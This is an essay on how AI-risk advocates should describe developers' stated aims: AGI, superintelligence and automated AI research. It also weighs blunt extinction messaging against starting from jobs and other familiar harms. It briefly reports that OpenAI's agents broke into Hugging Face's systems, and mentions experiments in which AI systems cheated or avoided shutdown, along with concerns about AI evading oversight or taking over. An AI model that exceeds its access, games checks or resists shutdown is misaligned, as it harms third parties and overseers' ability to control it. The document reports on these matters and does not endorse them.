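# How AI risk advocates should describe what AI developers are trying to build

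## What AI developers say they are trying to build

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI models say publicly that they aim to build systems more capable than people. Advocates, meaning the people and organisations that campaign for action on severe risks from advanced AI, consider this aim dangerous and want voters and lawmakers to know about it, but they disagree about how to describe it. The companies and their leaders ("developers" for short) define their terms loosely, revise them often and sometimes admit that the aim is hard to take seriously.

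In his January 2025 blog post *Reflections*, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI, the company he runs and the maker of ChatGPT, had begun to look past human-level AI "to superintelligence in the true sense of the word". He added that this "sounds like science fiction right now". An advocate with one sentence to describe the post to a voter or a member of Congress faces a difficult choice. She can repeat the aim and risk sounding far-fetched. She can start with something the listener already worries about, such as their job, and mention superintelligence later or not at all. She can leave the claim out because it may also be advertising. She must also decide whether to portray OpenAI as a wrongdoer or as a company taking a bad gamble.

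Framing means choosing and wording the aspects of an issue that an audience will weigh most, and each of those sentences would be a frame. Salience is how important people think an issue is compared with other issues. For example, a voter may agree that superintelligence is dangerous but still vote based on rents. A party cue is a signal from party leaders or partisan media about which side of an issue supporters should take.

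The debate has three audiences: the public, who vote and answer polls; lawmakers, who write the rules and need wording that will hold up in a hearing; and the developers' own staff, who build the systems and can object internally. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) lists 1,134 staff at OpenAI and other companies among those whose calls in July 2026 came before OpenAI's latest safety proposal.

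### AGI, superintelligence and automated AI research

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual or economically valuable work, though definitions differ. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, describes AGI as human-level ability or better across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. It also cites a 1997 definition from the field of international security, which covered systems usable in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. OpenAI's charter, which METR dates to 2018, defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". VentureBeat (2025) quotes a looser OpenAI definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans".

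Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed five levels of AGI in 2023. The lowest, "Emerging", requires only that a system match unskilled people at non-physical tasks. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, written from the advocates' side, reserves "full AGI" for a system that can do, on its own, all the mental work that the most capable humans do. A system could reach the "Emerging" level long before it met that definition. A listener therefore learns rather little from "OpenAI is trying to build AGI" unless the speaker says which definition she means.

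Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. In 2023, OpenAI described it as AI dramatically more capable than even AGI. The company's later policy proposals described it in terms a lawmaker can picture, as AI "outperforming the smartest humans even when they are assisted by AI", according to a press article that europe.pub reposted.

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of building their successors. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a scheme from the research group Epoch AI to divide that work into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing the research, building code and datasets, running the training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. When each generation of systems speeds up work on the next, the process becomes recursive self-improvement, which the companies abbreviate to RSI. Altman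 wrote in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that its use to speed up AI research may be the most significant thing about advanced AI.

### OpenAI's statements, 2018 to 2026

OpenAI wrote in its charter that it would try to build safe and beneficial AGI directly, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others do so. It worried that the last stage of development might become a race without enough time for safety precautions. It promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it.

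By 2023 OpenAI was writing about what lies beyond AGI. Its *Governance of superintelligence* said it was conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. It also asked why, given the risks, anyone should build this technology. The first reason it gave was that the technology would lead to "a much better world than what we can imagine today".

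Altman's tone has varied. In December 2024, Time reported his guess that AGI would arrive sooner than most people think and "matter much less", with a long continuation from AGI to superintelligence. A few weeks later, in *Reflections*, he wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI" and was turning towards superintelligence. He expected superintelligent tools to speed up scientific discovery and thereby increase prosperity. He went further in June 2025. Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* quotes him as writing that "before anything else, we are a superintelligence research company".

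In October 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman gave dates for the company's aim of automating AI research. On a livestream, he described a research assistant at the level of an intern by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). The Decoder, a technology news site, gave the second deadline as March 2028 and described the system as fully autonomous and able to run its own research.

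OpenAI has kept its March 2028 deadline but changed its description of what it plans to build by then. In June 2026, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set out three goals in *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026): an automated AI researcher, a faster-growing economy, and a "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth. They wrote that by March 2028, AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research "in tandem with our own researchers". They also wrote that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want", and called it dangerous. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* interpreted this as a retreat from full autonomy, but left open whether the reasons were technical or social.

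The retreat looks smaller given OpenAI's later announcement. On 6 September 2026 the company said that, by its own measurements, it had reached the intern stage, and that it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It defines an intern as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) describes the automated researcher as a system that could set its own research questions, though OpenAI itself wrote of a researcher working "under human supervision". OpenAI also reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. But people still set the research priorities, and over the previous six months more than half of the agents' successful tasks of a length that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least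 one human intervention.

But OpenAI says it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI", where "aligned" means that the systems' aims stay in line with human intentions. It wrote that the benefits of automated research do not necessarily mean it should pursue rapid RSI. In the closing section of the same document, it called progress towards aligned RSI important for its mission. An advocate needs to know both passages to quote either one fairly.

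The most recent change came on 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. In that post, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but also asked for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control of the future. In an accompanying message, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman wrote that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increases and human abilities grow, and that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming.

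Altman and Brockman proposed setting thresholds by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each next word, on average, a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of ten, and a lower score means better prediction. To pass a threshold, a developer would have to show that it has sufficient safeguards. At the first threshold, the test would be whether people can still monitor what the models do. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies keep to it, or what would happen to one that did not. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the post, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since a safeguard requirement would constrain developers if somebody enforced it, but nobody can yet name a system that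 the proposal would forbid.

### The other developers

In *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter published on 30 July 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that "developing superintelligence is now in sight" and that the company had begun to see glimpses of its systems improving themselves, slowly for now. He said Meta wants to bring everyone a "personal superintelligence" that would know its user well and help with that user's own goals. He contrasted this with the aim of unnamed others in the industry who, he claimed, want superintelligence directed centrally at automating all valuable work, with humanity living "on a dole of its output". He also conceded that superintelligence will raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it releases openly.

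Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risks* reports that Microsoft set up a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman to pursue "humanist superintelligence", meaning advanced capabilities that serve people. Suleyman promised to develop safety guardrails alongside those capabilities.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has preferred the term "powerful AI" to "AGI", partly because he thought "AGI" had gathered too many associations with science fiction. In an essay of October 2024, he likened the AI he expected to a country of geniuses in a data centre. He was forecasting what AI would become, so an advocate who presents this as Anthropic's product plan changes its meaning. According to The Decoder, Anthropic called for the option to pause AI development in June 2026, a few days before Altman and Pachocki raised the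 possibility of slowing it.

When Elon Musk launched xAI in July 2023, he said its goal was to understand the true nature of the universe. That goal doesn't specify a level of capability, so it does not by itself support the claim that xAI intends to surpass human ability. The Google DeepMind researchers' five levels do specify capability, but a scale for measuring AGI does not commit anyone to building it. METR reports that multiple AI companies have said they intend to build AGI, which is about as much as an advocate should say about "the AI companies" as a group.

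The developers disagree most clearly about what the systems are for. Zuckerberg said Meta wants to serve individual users, while his unnamed rivals want to automate work. His description of the rivals fits OpenAI's 2018 charter fairly well, because the charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It is a poor fit for OpenAI's 2026 statements, in which Altman and Pachocki promise everyone a personal AGI and reject total automation. If an advocate relies on the 2018 definition alone, opponents will cite the June 2026 text in reply.

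### Different words for investors, lawmakers and users

OpenAI also describes its aim differently to different audiences. To users, it describes a helper. In October 2025, The Decoder reported that the goal was a personal AGI that would assist people at work and in everyday life, connected to ChatGPT, a web browser and future devices. In *Our principles*, an April statement, Altman (2026) said the goal was to put "truly general AI" into as many hands as possible. TechRadar found its language much softer than that of his 2025 essay, which described humanity as close to building digital superintelligence.

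Developers talk more about danger when they address lawmakers and diplomats. The policy proposals that describe AI outperforming the smartest humans also contain a warning that without proper mitigation "people will be harmed", and they mention monitoring for AI systems that evade human control. According to Constantin, Altman told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that countries should adopt shared standards for the most advanced AI.

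With investors, developers have defined their goal in terms of money. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* relays a report in The Information, a business publication, that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as systems that outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and also generate returns of around $100 billion or more for early investors. The report describes the contract as it stood at the time, so advocates who cite it should give that date. The June 2026 plan also had an investor audience. 赵, in *OpenAI官宣IPO后，Altman发文阐述“三大目标”*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, notes that the plan followed OpenAI's announcement of a stock market listing and sees a public-relations purpose in the timing. Similarly, Meta's letter came out hours before the company's quarterly earnings call, according to Windows Central's *Zuckerberg's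 latest AI pitch isn't about replacing you* (2025).

These versions don't flatly contradict each other, since the same piece of software could be a personal assistant, outperform the smartest humans and generate $100 billion in returns. But a listener who has heard only about the personal assistant will find it far-fetched when an advocate describes a system that outperforms the smartest humans, so the advocate will need the company's own page ready to show.

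### Goals, effects, risks and motives

Much of the trouble in describing developers comes from confusing four kinds of statement. A stated goal is what a developer says it is trying to build or bring about. An expected effect is a result the developer predicts from its work, whether or not it seeks it. An accepted risk is a harm the developer says is possible but goes ahead despite. An imputed motive is a reason a critic attributes to the developer, such as greed or a wish for power. A developer's own page can show what it has said about goals, effects and risks, but a claim about its motive needs other evidence. Whether the developer means what it says is a separate question.

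OpenAI has said enough to fill the first three rows of the table below, and its observers fill the fourth.

| Kind of statement | From the record on OpenAI | A sentence that the record supports |
|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | An automated AI researcher by March 2028 (OpenAI) | "OpenAI says it is building an AI system to do AI research, and hopes to have it by March 2028." |
| Expected effect | AI doing AI research will determine the pace of progress within a few years (Altman and Pachocki) | "OpenAI's leaders expect AI itself to set the speed of AI progress." |
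| Accepted risk | More capable systems can become harder to monitor, and safety work may not keep pace (OpenAI) | "OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to take this all the way safely." |
| Imputed motive | The June 2026 plan served public relations ahead of a stock market listing (赵) | "One financial journalist thinks the plan was partly aimed at investors." |

AI developers mostly, but not always, describe the effects they expect as good. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted Altman on superintelligent AI: "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world". But in *Our principles* he wrote that governments may need to consider new economic models if everyone is to share in the gains, and that extremely capable AI models might make it easier to create a new pathogen.

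In a post of 14 September 2026, recalled in the Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, Altman named two very bad possible outcomes of AI progress: AI takes control of the future away from people, or power ends up with one person or one company. Pachocki warned the same month against people being "left behind by unchecked progress", according to Outlook Business. Both men went on building AI, so these risks can be called "accepted". But OpenAI has also promised to slow or stop work that it cannot sufficiently safeguard, and it paused some training in the summer of 2026 after its agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. It is accurate to say that OpenAI is proceeding although it says people could lose control, but not that OpenAI is willing to lose control, which is the opposite of what Altman and Brockman have written.

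Advocates are most likely to confuse stated goals, expected effects and motives when they talk about jobs. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and says that it is trying to build them. That is a stated goal about what the systems can do. "OpenAI expects most people to lose their jobs" would be an expected effect, and the company's charter contains no such forecast. "OpenAI wants to put people out of work" attributes a motive, and the company could answer by pointing to Altman and Pachocki's rejection of total automation. An advocate who believes that mass unemployment will follow can still say so as her own prediction: "OpenAI is trying to build systems that do most paid work better than people, and I think that will cost many of you your jobs."

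## The case for stating the goal outright

According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an advocate who talks to voters only about jobs leaves out the main thing. MIRI is a nonprofit that worked for years on the technical problem of keeping advanced AI under control and now works mostly on policy and communications. Its staff want advocates to say that companies are trying to build superintelligence and that it could kill everyone. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, has argued for this at length, and ControlAI, a campaigning nonprofit, takes the same message to legislators in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States.

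People who favor stating the goal outright give three reasons. The first is that advocates have a duty to be honest about what worries them. The second is that listeners notice evasion, and they are less likely to take a claim seriously if the speaker seems embarrassed by it. The third is that lawmakers cannot act on a danger nobody has told them about. The duty to be honest would hold even if plain speech lost votes. The other two reasons are claims about how people behave, and they could be wrong.

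### A duty of honesty

In a May 2024 strategy document, MIRI said it aims to convince the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide (MIRI, 2024). Several people had advised its communications manager to be more diplomatic and to build credibility rather than risk it by sounding weird. MIRI declined, partly for honesty and partly for tactical reasons. Many other organisations already build coalitions and trade favours, and many of their staff agree with MIRI in private but say something weaker in public, so the debate lacked candid advocates. MIRI also argued that audiences are numb to ordinary political talk and can tell when someone is manipulating them. The measures MIRI wants are so drastic that, in its view, only the full message will move anyone to take them.

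The point about a gap gives MIRI a good reason to be blunt, but it leaves everyone else free to carry on as before, since a debate can include both candid and diplomatic voices. Soares (2025) goes further in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, urging more people, perhaps especially those who work in AI policy, to say what they actually believe "loudly and often". The essay was published before the release of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book he wrote with MIRI's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky.

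Soares uses "courage" to describe the content of what someone says, and he is explicit that it has nothing to do with rudeness. An advocate can tell a senator that he needn't agree with her, give her honest reading of the evidence, and offer to work with him where their interests overlap in the meantime. Soares's test is whether she has named the key issue and said how bad she thinks it is. He approves of a speaker who calls the race to superintelligence ridiculously risky and says humanity shouldn't be running it, but disapproves of one who fears superintelligence and instead says we can all agree it would be bad if AI helped terrorists make bioweapons.

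The duty depends on what the speaker believes, so it cannot provide one script for every advocate. A biosecurity specialist who worries mainly about bioweapons, for example, could say the same words and pass the test.

It is also unclear how far the duty reaches. An advocate who says AI will destroy jobs, and believes it, has not lied. An advocate who misstates her reasons does worse, for example by telling a lawmaker that she wants a rule because of deepfakes when she wants it as a step towards stopping superintelligence. Many cases fall between these two, where a speaker starts with one true concern and leaves another for later. A duty not to mislead is easier to defend than a duty to raise extinction in every meeting. One commenter under the essay agreed strongly with Soares that people who share their concerns should do so without shame, but was not convinced that they should always share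 them.

### What listeners pick up

On the book's website, Soares responds to readers who suspect that all this is naive. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, he names four problems with steering the conversation to job loss, chatbot-assisted bioterrorism or data centres' water use: people see through it, it is probably unnecessary, it leads to the wrong remedies, and there may be no time for it.

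He argues that people see through arguments from a secondary worry because these arguments tend to look slightly off. The speaker has reasons for thinking the worry is secondary, and others can see those reasons too. The more of these arguments listeners hear, the more likely they are to conclude that she is confused or hiding something, and neither makes her a promising ally.

In the essay, Soares also argues that an advocate's manner matters, because people are very good at reading social cues. If she acts as though it were shameful to believe that AI could kill everyone, her listener will treat the belief that way, but he is more likely to take it seriously if she presents it as a serious threat. Soares thinks advocates have every right to speak confidently, because Nobel laureates, heads of AI companies and some of the most cited researchers in the field share the concern.

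His favourite illustration is a dinner with an elected official. Soares had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest thing any of them said was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that he was much more worried that recursive self-improvement, which he thought could start within three years, would produce a superintelligence that wiped people out. The story shows that at least one politician had much bigger worries than the people trying to warn him voiced. But he held this view before anyone at the table was frank with him, so the story is weak evidence on whether frankness persuades people who don't already share it.

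The book's endorsements are broader evidence, and Soares is fairly open about how he gathered them. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one said they didn't have time. People with a slight personal connection to the pair, including former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, also responded well. Cold emails to celebrities mostly failed, and most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment. This is decent evidence that respected people will publicly endorse a blunt book. It doesn't show that a milder book would have done worse, because nobody sought endorsements for one as a comparison.

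SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, is the hardest case to interpret. The legislature weakened and passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed it. Soares, who loosely describes the bill as requiring AI companies to file annual safety reports, had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. One of them, a friend of his, took the veto as proof that this advice was wrong, since the bill had already been slightly too controversial. Soares drew the opposite lesson because Senator Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance were talking about AI regulation as a gift to China or to the big technology firms, which suggested to him that politicians had never understood the bill as being about extinction. He thinks they had little reason to, when people who feared for everyone's lives were asking for annual paperwork. He admits that the episode doesn't settle which interpretation is right.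 The friend later said that the book's endorsements were "slightly breaking" their model of what Washington would tolerate, but added that success in 2025 doesn't show that the same approach would have worked in 2023.

### A danger nobody has named

Lawmakers work by compromise, and MIRI fears that this would make any law meant to prevent extinction useless. A legislator who supports an AI bill because of deepfakes will trade away a clause that has nothing to do with them, while one who thinks his children could die without that clause will refuse. MIRI therefore concludes that policymakers will pass strong enough laws, and enforce them, only if they "actually get it".

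The book's website makes the same point about remedies. Rules that make sense for deepfakes, or even for AI-assisted bioterrorism, are very different from rules that would stop a company from building superintelligence. Soares grants that the issues overlap and that advocates can build support by emphasising the overlap. But he thinks the world is extremely unlikely to stumble into an adequate response to a problem it isn't looking at. He also doubts there is time to spend years easing people in with familiar issues, given that heads of AI companies talk about AI that outperforms human researchers within one to four years.

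ControlAI calls the obstacle to preventing superintelligence an "awareness gap". Andrea (2026), writing for the organisation, says that prevention will take money, diplomatic leverage and sustained attention, and that no government will commit these to a threat it does not believe in. When ControlAI began, almost nobody was raising the extinction risk directly with lawmakers, and many of the lawmakers it met had never heard of the risk. It meets them one by one and tells them "without mincing words", and it reports that roughly half of the British lawmakers it briefs go on to support its campaign.

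Advocates need to do more than brief politicians privately. In the discussion under Andrea's post, ControlAI describes much of its approach as building common knowledge, so that "people know that other people know about this risk". If forty members of a parliament each worry about superintelligence but believe the others would laugh, none of them will speak, and each will take the others' silence as confirmation. Another private briefing would not change this, but a public list of their names might. Soares reports what looks like the same problem in Washington, where some members of Congress had praised the book privately but none would yet endorse it publicly.

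This is the best of the three reasons for naming superintelligence in public, because it explains why a danger could be widely feared and still go unmentioned. Naming superintelligence does not require advocates to demand everything at once. MIRI calls for a shutdown, but it also makes the smaller request that governments and AI companies prepare an "off-switch", the rules and technical controls they would need to halt dangerous development if they decided to. Its chief executive made that smaller request to a committee of Canadian MPs in November 2025 and, as one of the MPs recalled, said that a global shutdown was not politically feasible at present. An organisation can ask for less than it wants and still be candid if it explains why.

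### Connor Leahy before the Canadian MPs

The same committee heard a fuller version of the approach on 1 December 2025 from Connor Leahy, who at the time ran Conjecture, an AI safety research firm, and advised ControlAI. The House of Commons' *Evidence* (2025) records that he began with the hole in the ozone layer, which scientists reported in 1985, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which rival powers agreed to phase out the chemicals responsible. He then said that AI scientists and the heads of major AI companies had warned in 2023 of a risk of extinction from AI, and that the leading companies were racing to develop superintelligence, the kind of AI that posed this risk.

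He explained the danger in terms that need no technical background: engineers grow these systems from vast amounts of data instead of writing them line by line, and do not understand the result, yet nobody would build a nuclear power plant without knowing how to control the reaction. He recommended that Canada publicly recognise superintelligence as a security threat that could cause extinction, begin negotiating an international prohibition, and prevent such systems from being developed on its own soil.

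Leahy gave the common-knowledge argument almost in full when asked how governments could act quickly. He said companies openly advertise superintelligence as their primary goal and their people "go to parties and brag" about it. He therefore saw acknowledging the risk in national and international debate as a first step towards stigmatising the work and perhaps outlawing it.

Two parts of Leahy's testimony needed more care. He defined superintelligence as AI that outdoes all humans at all relevant tasks and can act "beyond human oversight and control". The companies do pursue the capability, but no developer says it is trying to build something uncontrollable. By including the loss of control in his definition, Leahy assumed what he needed to prove. He also told the MPs that the companies were hurrying because they wanted to outrun legislation. He labelled this claim about their motive as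 his opinion, but gave no evidence for it in his opening statement.

The MPs took Leahy seriously. According to the House of Commons transcript, Mr. Thériault called the presentations by Leahy and a colleague "quite compelling" and raised the charge of alarmism mainly to answer it. Ms. Lapointe found the comments very disturbing. Mr. Sari said he wouldn't necessarily call them alarming, but "very factual", and then asked whether the witnesses wanted to halt the development of these systems or their use. Mr. Barrett asked what would happen if Russia or China stayed out of a treaty. The MPs would have had no reason to ask these policy questions of a witness who had spent his five minutes on deepfakes. But asking them didn't commit the MPs to anything.

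### Whether conviction is what is missing

Some of the sharpest objections came from people who share Soares's fear of AI. In a comment on his essay, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, agreed that advocates should not seem ashamed of their beliefs, but thought they should not treat a belief as obvious when their audience doesn't find it obvious. Those listeners wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue or thinks they are idiots, and they no longer feel free to ask for the speaker's reasons. Shlegeris states his own concerns plainly while signalling which ones he expects to be harder to accept. He finds that people easily accept that AI is a huge deal, but have more trouble accepting that an AI might want to take our stuff. Soares replied that he was not asking anyone to fake certainty or to condescend.

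They then disagreed about why advocates sound unsure in front of officials. Soares suspected that the cause was the field's constant internal argument over whether the chance of catastrophe is about 25% or above 90%. When an official asks an advocate how bad things look, she responds as if she were in that argument and conveys only doubt, even though she may be quite confident that the whole enterprise is reckless and should stop. Shlegeris found this implausible and said he knew nobody who spoke without conviction for that reason. He thought the message was damaged more by the fact that so many people who worry about AI safety work at AI companies. Another participant countered that few people manage to speak with conviction when the stakes feel high, and that Shlegeris's standard might be too low.

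Shlegeris said the people he knew who had worked on SB 1047 would happily say that it was ridiculous for AI companies to face no constraints that might help mitigate extreme risks. Soares thought this sentence was an example of the problem. He wrote that "risks" is a word for remote possibilities, and that the phrasing lets a speaker treat the danger as tiny at one time and large at another. He compared the situation to a car heading for a cliff, where one shouts "stop" rather than proposing a discussion of gravity risks.

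Shlegeris and Soares valued different things, as became clear when they discussed SB 1047. Shlegeris argued that a more restrictive bill would have been easier to attack and less likely to pass. He asked who would have switched from opposing it to supporting it, since the AI companies and investors who had lobbied against it surely would not have. Soares did not really contest this. He recalled advising that a bill aimed squarely at extinction would be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation, though he acknowledged that hindsight might be affecting his memory. He thought the actual bill had done harm by giving everyone the impression that annual safety reports could more or less handle the problem. Shlegeris thought the bill was worth passing because it would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover.

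They also gave different reasons for the friendlier mood in Washington. Shlegeris credited it almost entirely to AI getting better. Soares said that congressional staff had already received him well in the summer of 2023. He gave some credit to experiments in which AI systems cheated or avoided shutdown, and some to advocates who had spent two years being blunt in private meetings. Nobody outside those meetings can check either account. An advocate who finds her audience more receptive than in 2023 should probably not assume that her wording is the reason.

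### Bensinger and Alexander on strategic speech

In 2026 the dispute moved to X, and the criticism shifted to people with more power. Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, was answering a question about what effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good they can with their money and careers, had got wrong about AI. He complained of "caginess" and "soft-pedaling" in and around Anthropic and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and of a habit of trying to sound reassuringly mundane.

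The essayist Scott Alexander denied that people such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei hide their alarm, since Amodei had publicly put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. Alexander argued that they don't believe the situation is hopeless and that only a pause could work, which is why they hadn't said so. He also accused MIRI of helping to start the race by exciting Silicon Valley about superintelligence, and of undermining every strategy except its own. He feared that any support MIRI won would go into "knifing other safety advocates" while Sam Altman built AGI anyway.

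Bensinger answered that one can always find a frightening quotation by digging. He asked instead what an uninformed person would learn from Anthropic's average statement, weighted by how prominently the company displays it. Amodei had given his 25% on stage when asked for a number, and nobody outside the field knows what "really, really badly" means. He had told lawmakers that long-term risks were "abstract and distant" and suggested approaching them through more immediate ones, although he expects powerful AI within years. Bensinger added that he had never asked anyone at Anthropic to call the situation hopeless, and that a person can think she has a chance of making superintelligence safe and still sound the alarm about it.

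Bensinger's measure is good because it would detect an organisation that discloses its fears only where few people will see them. But neither he nor Alexander applied it systematically, and a handful of statements chosen by a critic cannot establish an average. Bensinger also holds Anthropic to a stricter standard than he would an ordinary advocate, because he thinks a company that endangers everyone owes the public the most prominent warning it can give. That duty does not apply to a charity that has built no AI.

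Bensinger denied that MIRI had sped up AI on balance, but he also conceded that it would be too glib to say that governments could easily ban superintelligence, which he considers hard but maybe doable. After criticism from Shlegeris, he apologised for the original post, which he called sloppy, and for seeming to condemn everyone at Open Philanthropy, many of whose staff he considered reasonable. Shlegeris had previously corrected him for misreading a reviewer of Yudkowsky and Soares's book as broadly content with how things were going. The reviewer had called the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI "enormously important", though he thought it much less likely than MIRI does.

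Campaigners for candour are prone to mistaking disagreement for timidity. Someone who is convinced that the danger is overwhelming, and that many people privately agree, will tend to hear a lower estimate as an evasion. Alexander was right that disagreement can sound just like timidity, but someone who disagrees needs an argument rather than the encouragement a timid speaker needs.

### Direct about the goal, uncertain about the outcome

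Distinguishing what a company is trying to build from what will happen if it succeeds narrows this dispute considerably. An advocate can point to OpenAI's stated goal on the company's website. Her estimate of the chance of extinction, however, is a judgement about something that has never happened, and informed people disagree widely about it. She can therefore state the goal as fact and still express uncertainty about the outcome.

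Readers of MIRI's strategy made this distinction themselves. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (2024) welcomed its straightforwardness but attacked Yudkowsky's record of predicting how AI would develop. Another reader defended him by comparison with climate science, which can make useful predictions about 2100 without forecasting the weather two months ahead. Likewise, the commenter who backed Soares on speaking without shame did not believe the claim in the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and proposed saying without shame instead that there is a real threat to humanity's survival and that society should do more about it.

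Soares objects when a speaker who is badly worried says, "In some unlikely but extreme cases, these companies put civilization at risk." This sentence omits what the companies are trying to build and gives lower odds than she believes. She could instead say, "OpenAI and Meta say they are working towards superintelligence, and I think there is perhaps a one-in-four chance that it would kill most people." The number should be her own estimate. Understating it to sound moderate can also backfire, because people constantly hear about small chances of enormous consequences and have learned to ignore them.

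Advocates can also make the opposite mistake and claim more certainty than they have. On the book's website, Soares writes of superintelligence and the companies racing to build it: "If they get there, everyone dies." He believes this, so he is being candid. An advocate who is less sure could say: "OpenAI is trying to automate AI research, admits that it does not yet know how to take that all the way safely, and I think the result could kill everyone." The claims about OpenAI rest on what the company has published, and "I think" shows that the last claim is the advocate's own judgement. One reader noticed that nearly all the examples Soares approves of use "I" in this way, while the ones he rejects tend to tell listeners what "we can all agree" on, which leaves them less room to make up their own minds.

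Both rewrites are uncertain about the probability but concrete about the outcome. Amodei's formula instead gave a precise number for an outcome that an outsider cannot picture. Leahy was inconsistent in this respect when he testified again in April 2026, by then as ControlAI's US director. When a senator asked what would motivate a superintelligent system, he replied, according to the Senate of Canada's *Evidence* (2026), that "the true answer is we don't know". But he had already told the committee that if anyone builds superintelligence, humanity will lose control over its future. One senator declined to question him, saying that she did not believe in the Butlerian Jihad, the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels.

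People who agree about the goal may still disagree about what to ask for. Soares hoped that people at 25% and people at 90% could at least say together that the race is ridiculous and should stop. A commenter at 25% on his essay refused, because a movement to stop AI makes things worse in many of the futures he considers likely. He compared such a movement to the Iranian leftists who argued confidently that the Shah's regime should end but turned out to have thought too little about how.

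## The case for starting from harms people already feel

An advocate who shares Soares's fear of superintelligence may still choose to talk to voters about their jobs, because she believes the extinction message is true but doesn't move most people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for this position in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They work at the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI; Blue State, a communications agency; and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. They want governments to guard against loss of control and extinction, but they think campaigners should win support for this by talking about jobs, children and relationships.

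By late 2025, prominent scientists had been warning the public for almost three years, and no mass movement had followed. About 60% of people told pollsters they worried about losing control of AI, and that share was steady. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after a widely reported 2023 statement on extinction risk. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

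Searches are weak evidence, as Trippenbach and colleagues admit, because they jump with the news and do not predict who will join a campaign. There may also be no movement simply because few people have heard the message. Alfour (2026) argues in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that most laypeople, like many of the lawmakers ControlAI has met, have never heard of extinction risk from AI. He has a stake in this explanation because he devised ControlAI's plan for approaching legislators. But if he is right, the lack of a movement does not show that many people have rejected the message. The 60% figure is compatible with either explanation, since people can tell a pollster that they worry about losing control of AI without having heard anyone argue the point.

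### From a worry to a law

Trippenbach and colleagues propose that a concern people already feel raises the salience of AI, that this salience creates what they call "policy demand", and that politicians meet that demand with rules that also reduce the most severe risks.

They base the first link on a June 2025 Seismic survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries. AI ranked low as a problem, below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. But 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships, and 69% of parents worried that their child might form a romantic relationship with an AI. The researchers conclude that people see AI as one of several things making life more pressured and less stable. A campaigner can therefore connect AI to problems people already rank highly, without first having to raise AI's own ranking. Their later survey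 of 1,063 Americans had similar results, with jobs and children as the strongest themes and extinction as the weakest.

The second link is better established in general than for AI. When few voters care about an issue, officials and lobbyists largely decide it, and the AI industry has money to spend on lobbying. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, reports that one pro-AI network of political committees has raised more than $75 million. Campaigns can overcome such opposition. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a history that credits nearly 300 American interest groups with a policy change since 1945, although a list of successes is little evidence of how often campaigns fail.

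Their own focus groups raise a doubt about starting with jobs. Participants cared deeply about work but rarely connected the threat to their own job with political action. They often thought it was up to them to retrain, and someone who responds to AI by signing up for a course can be very concerned without demanding anything of politicians.

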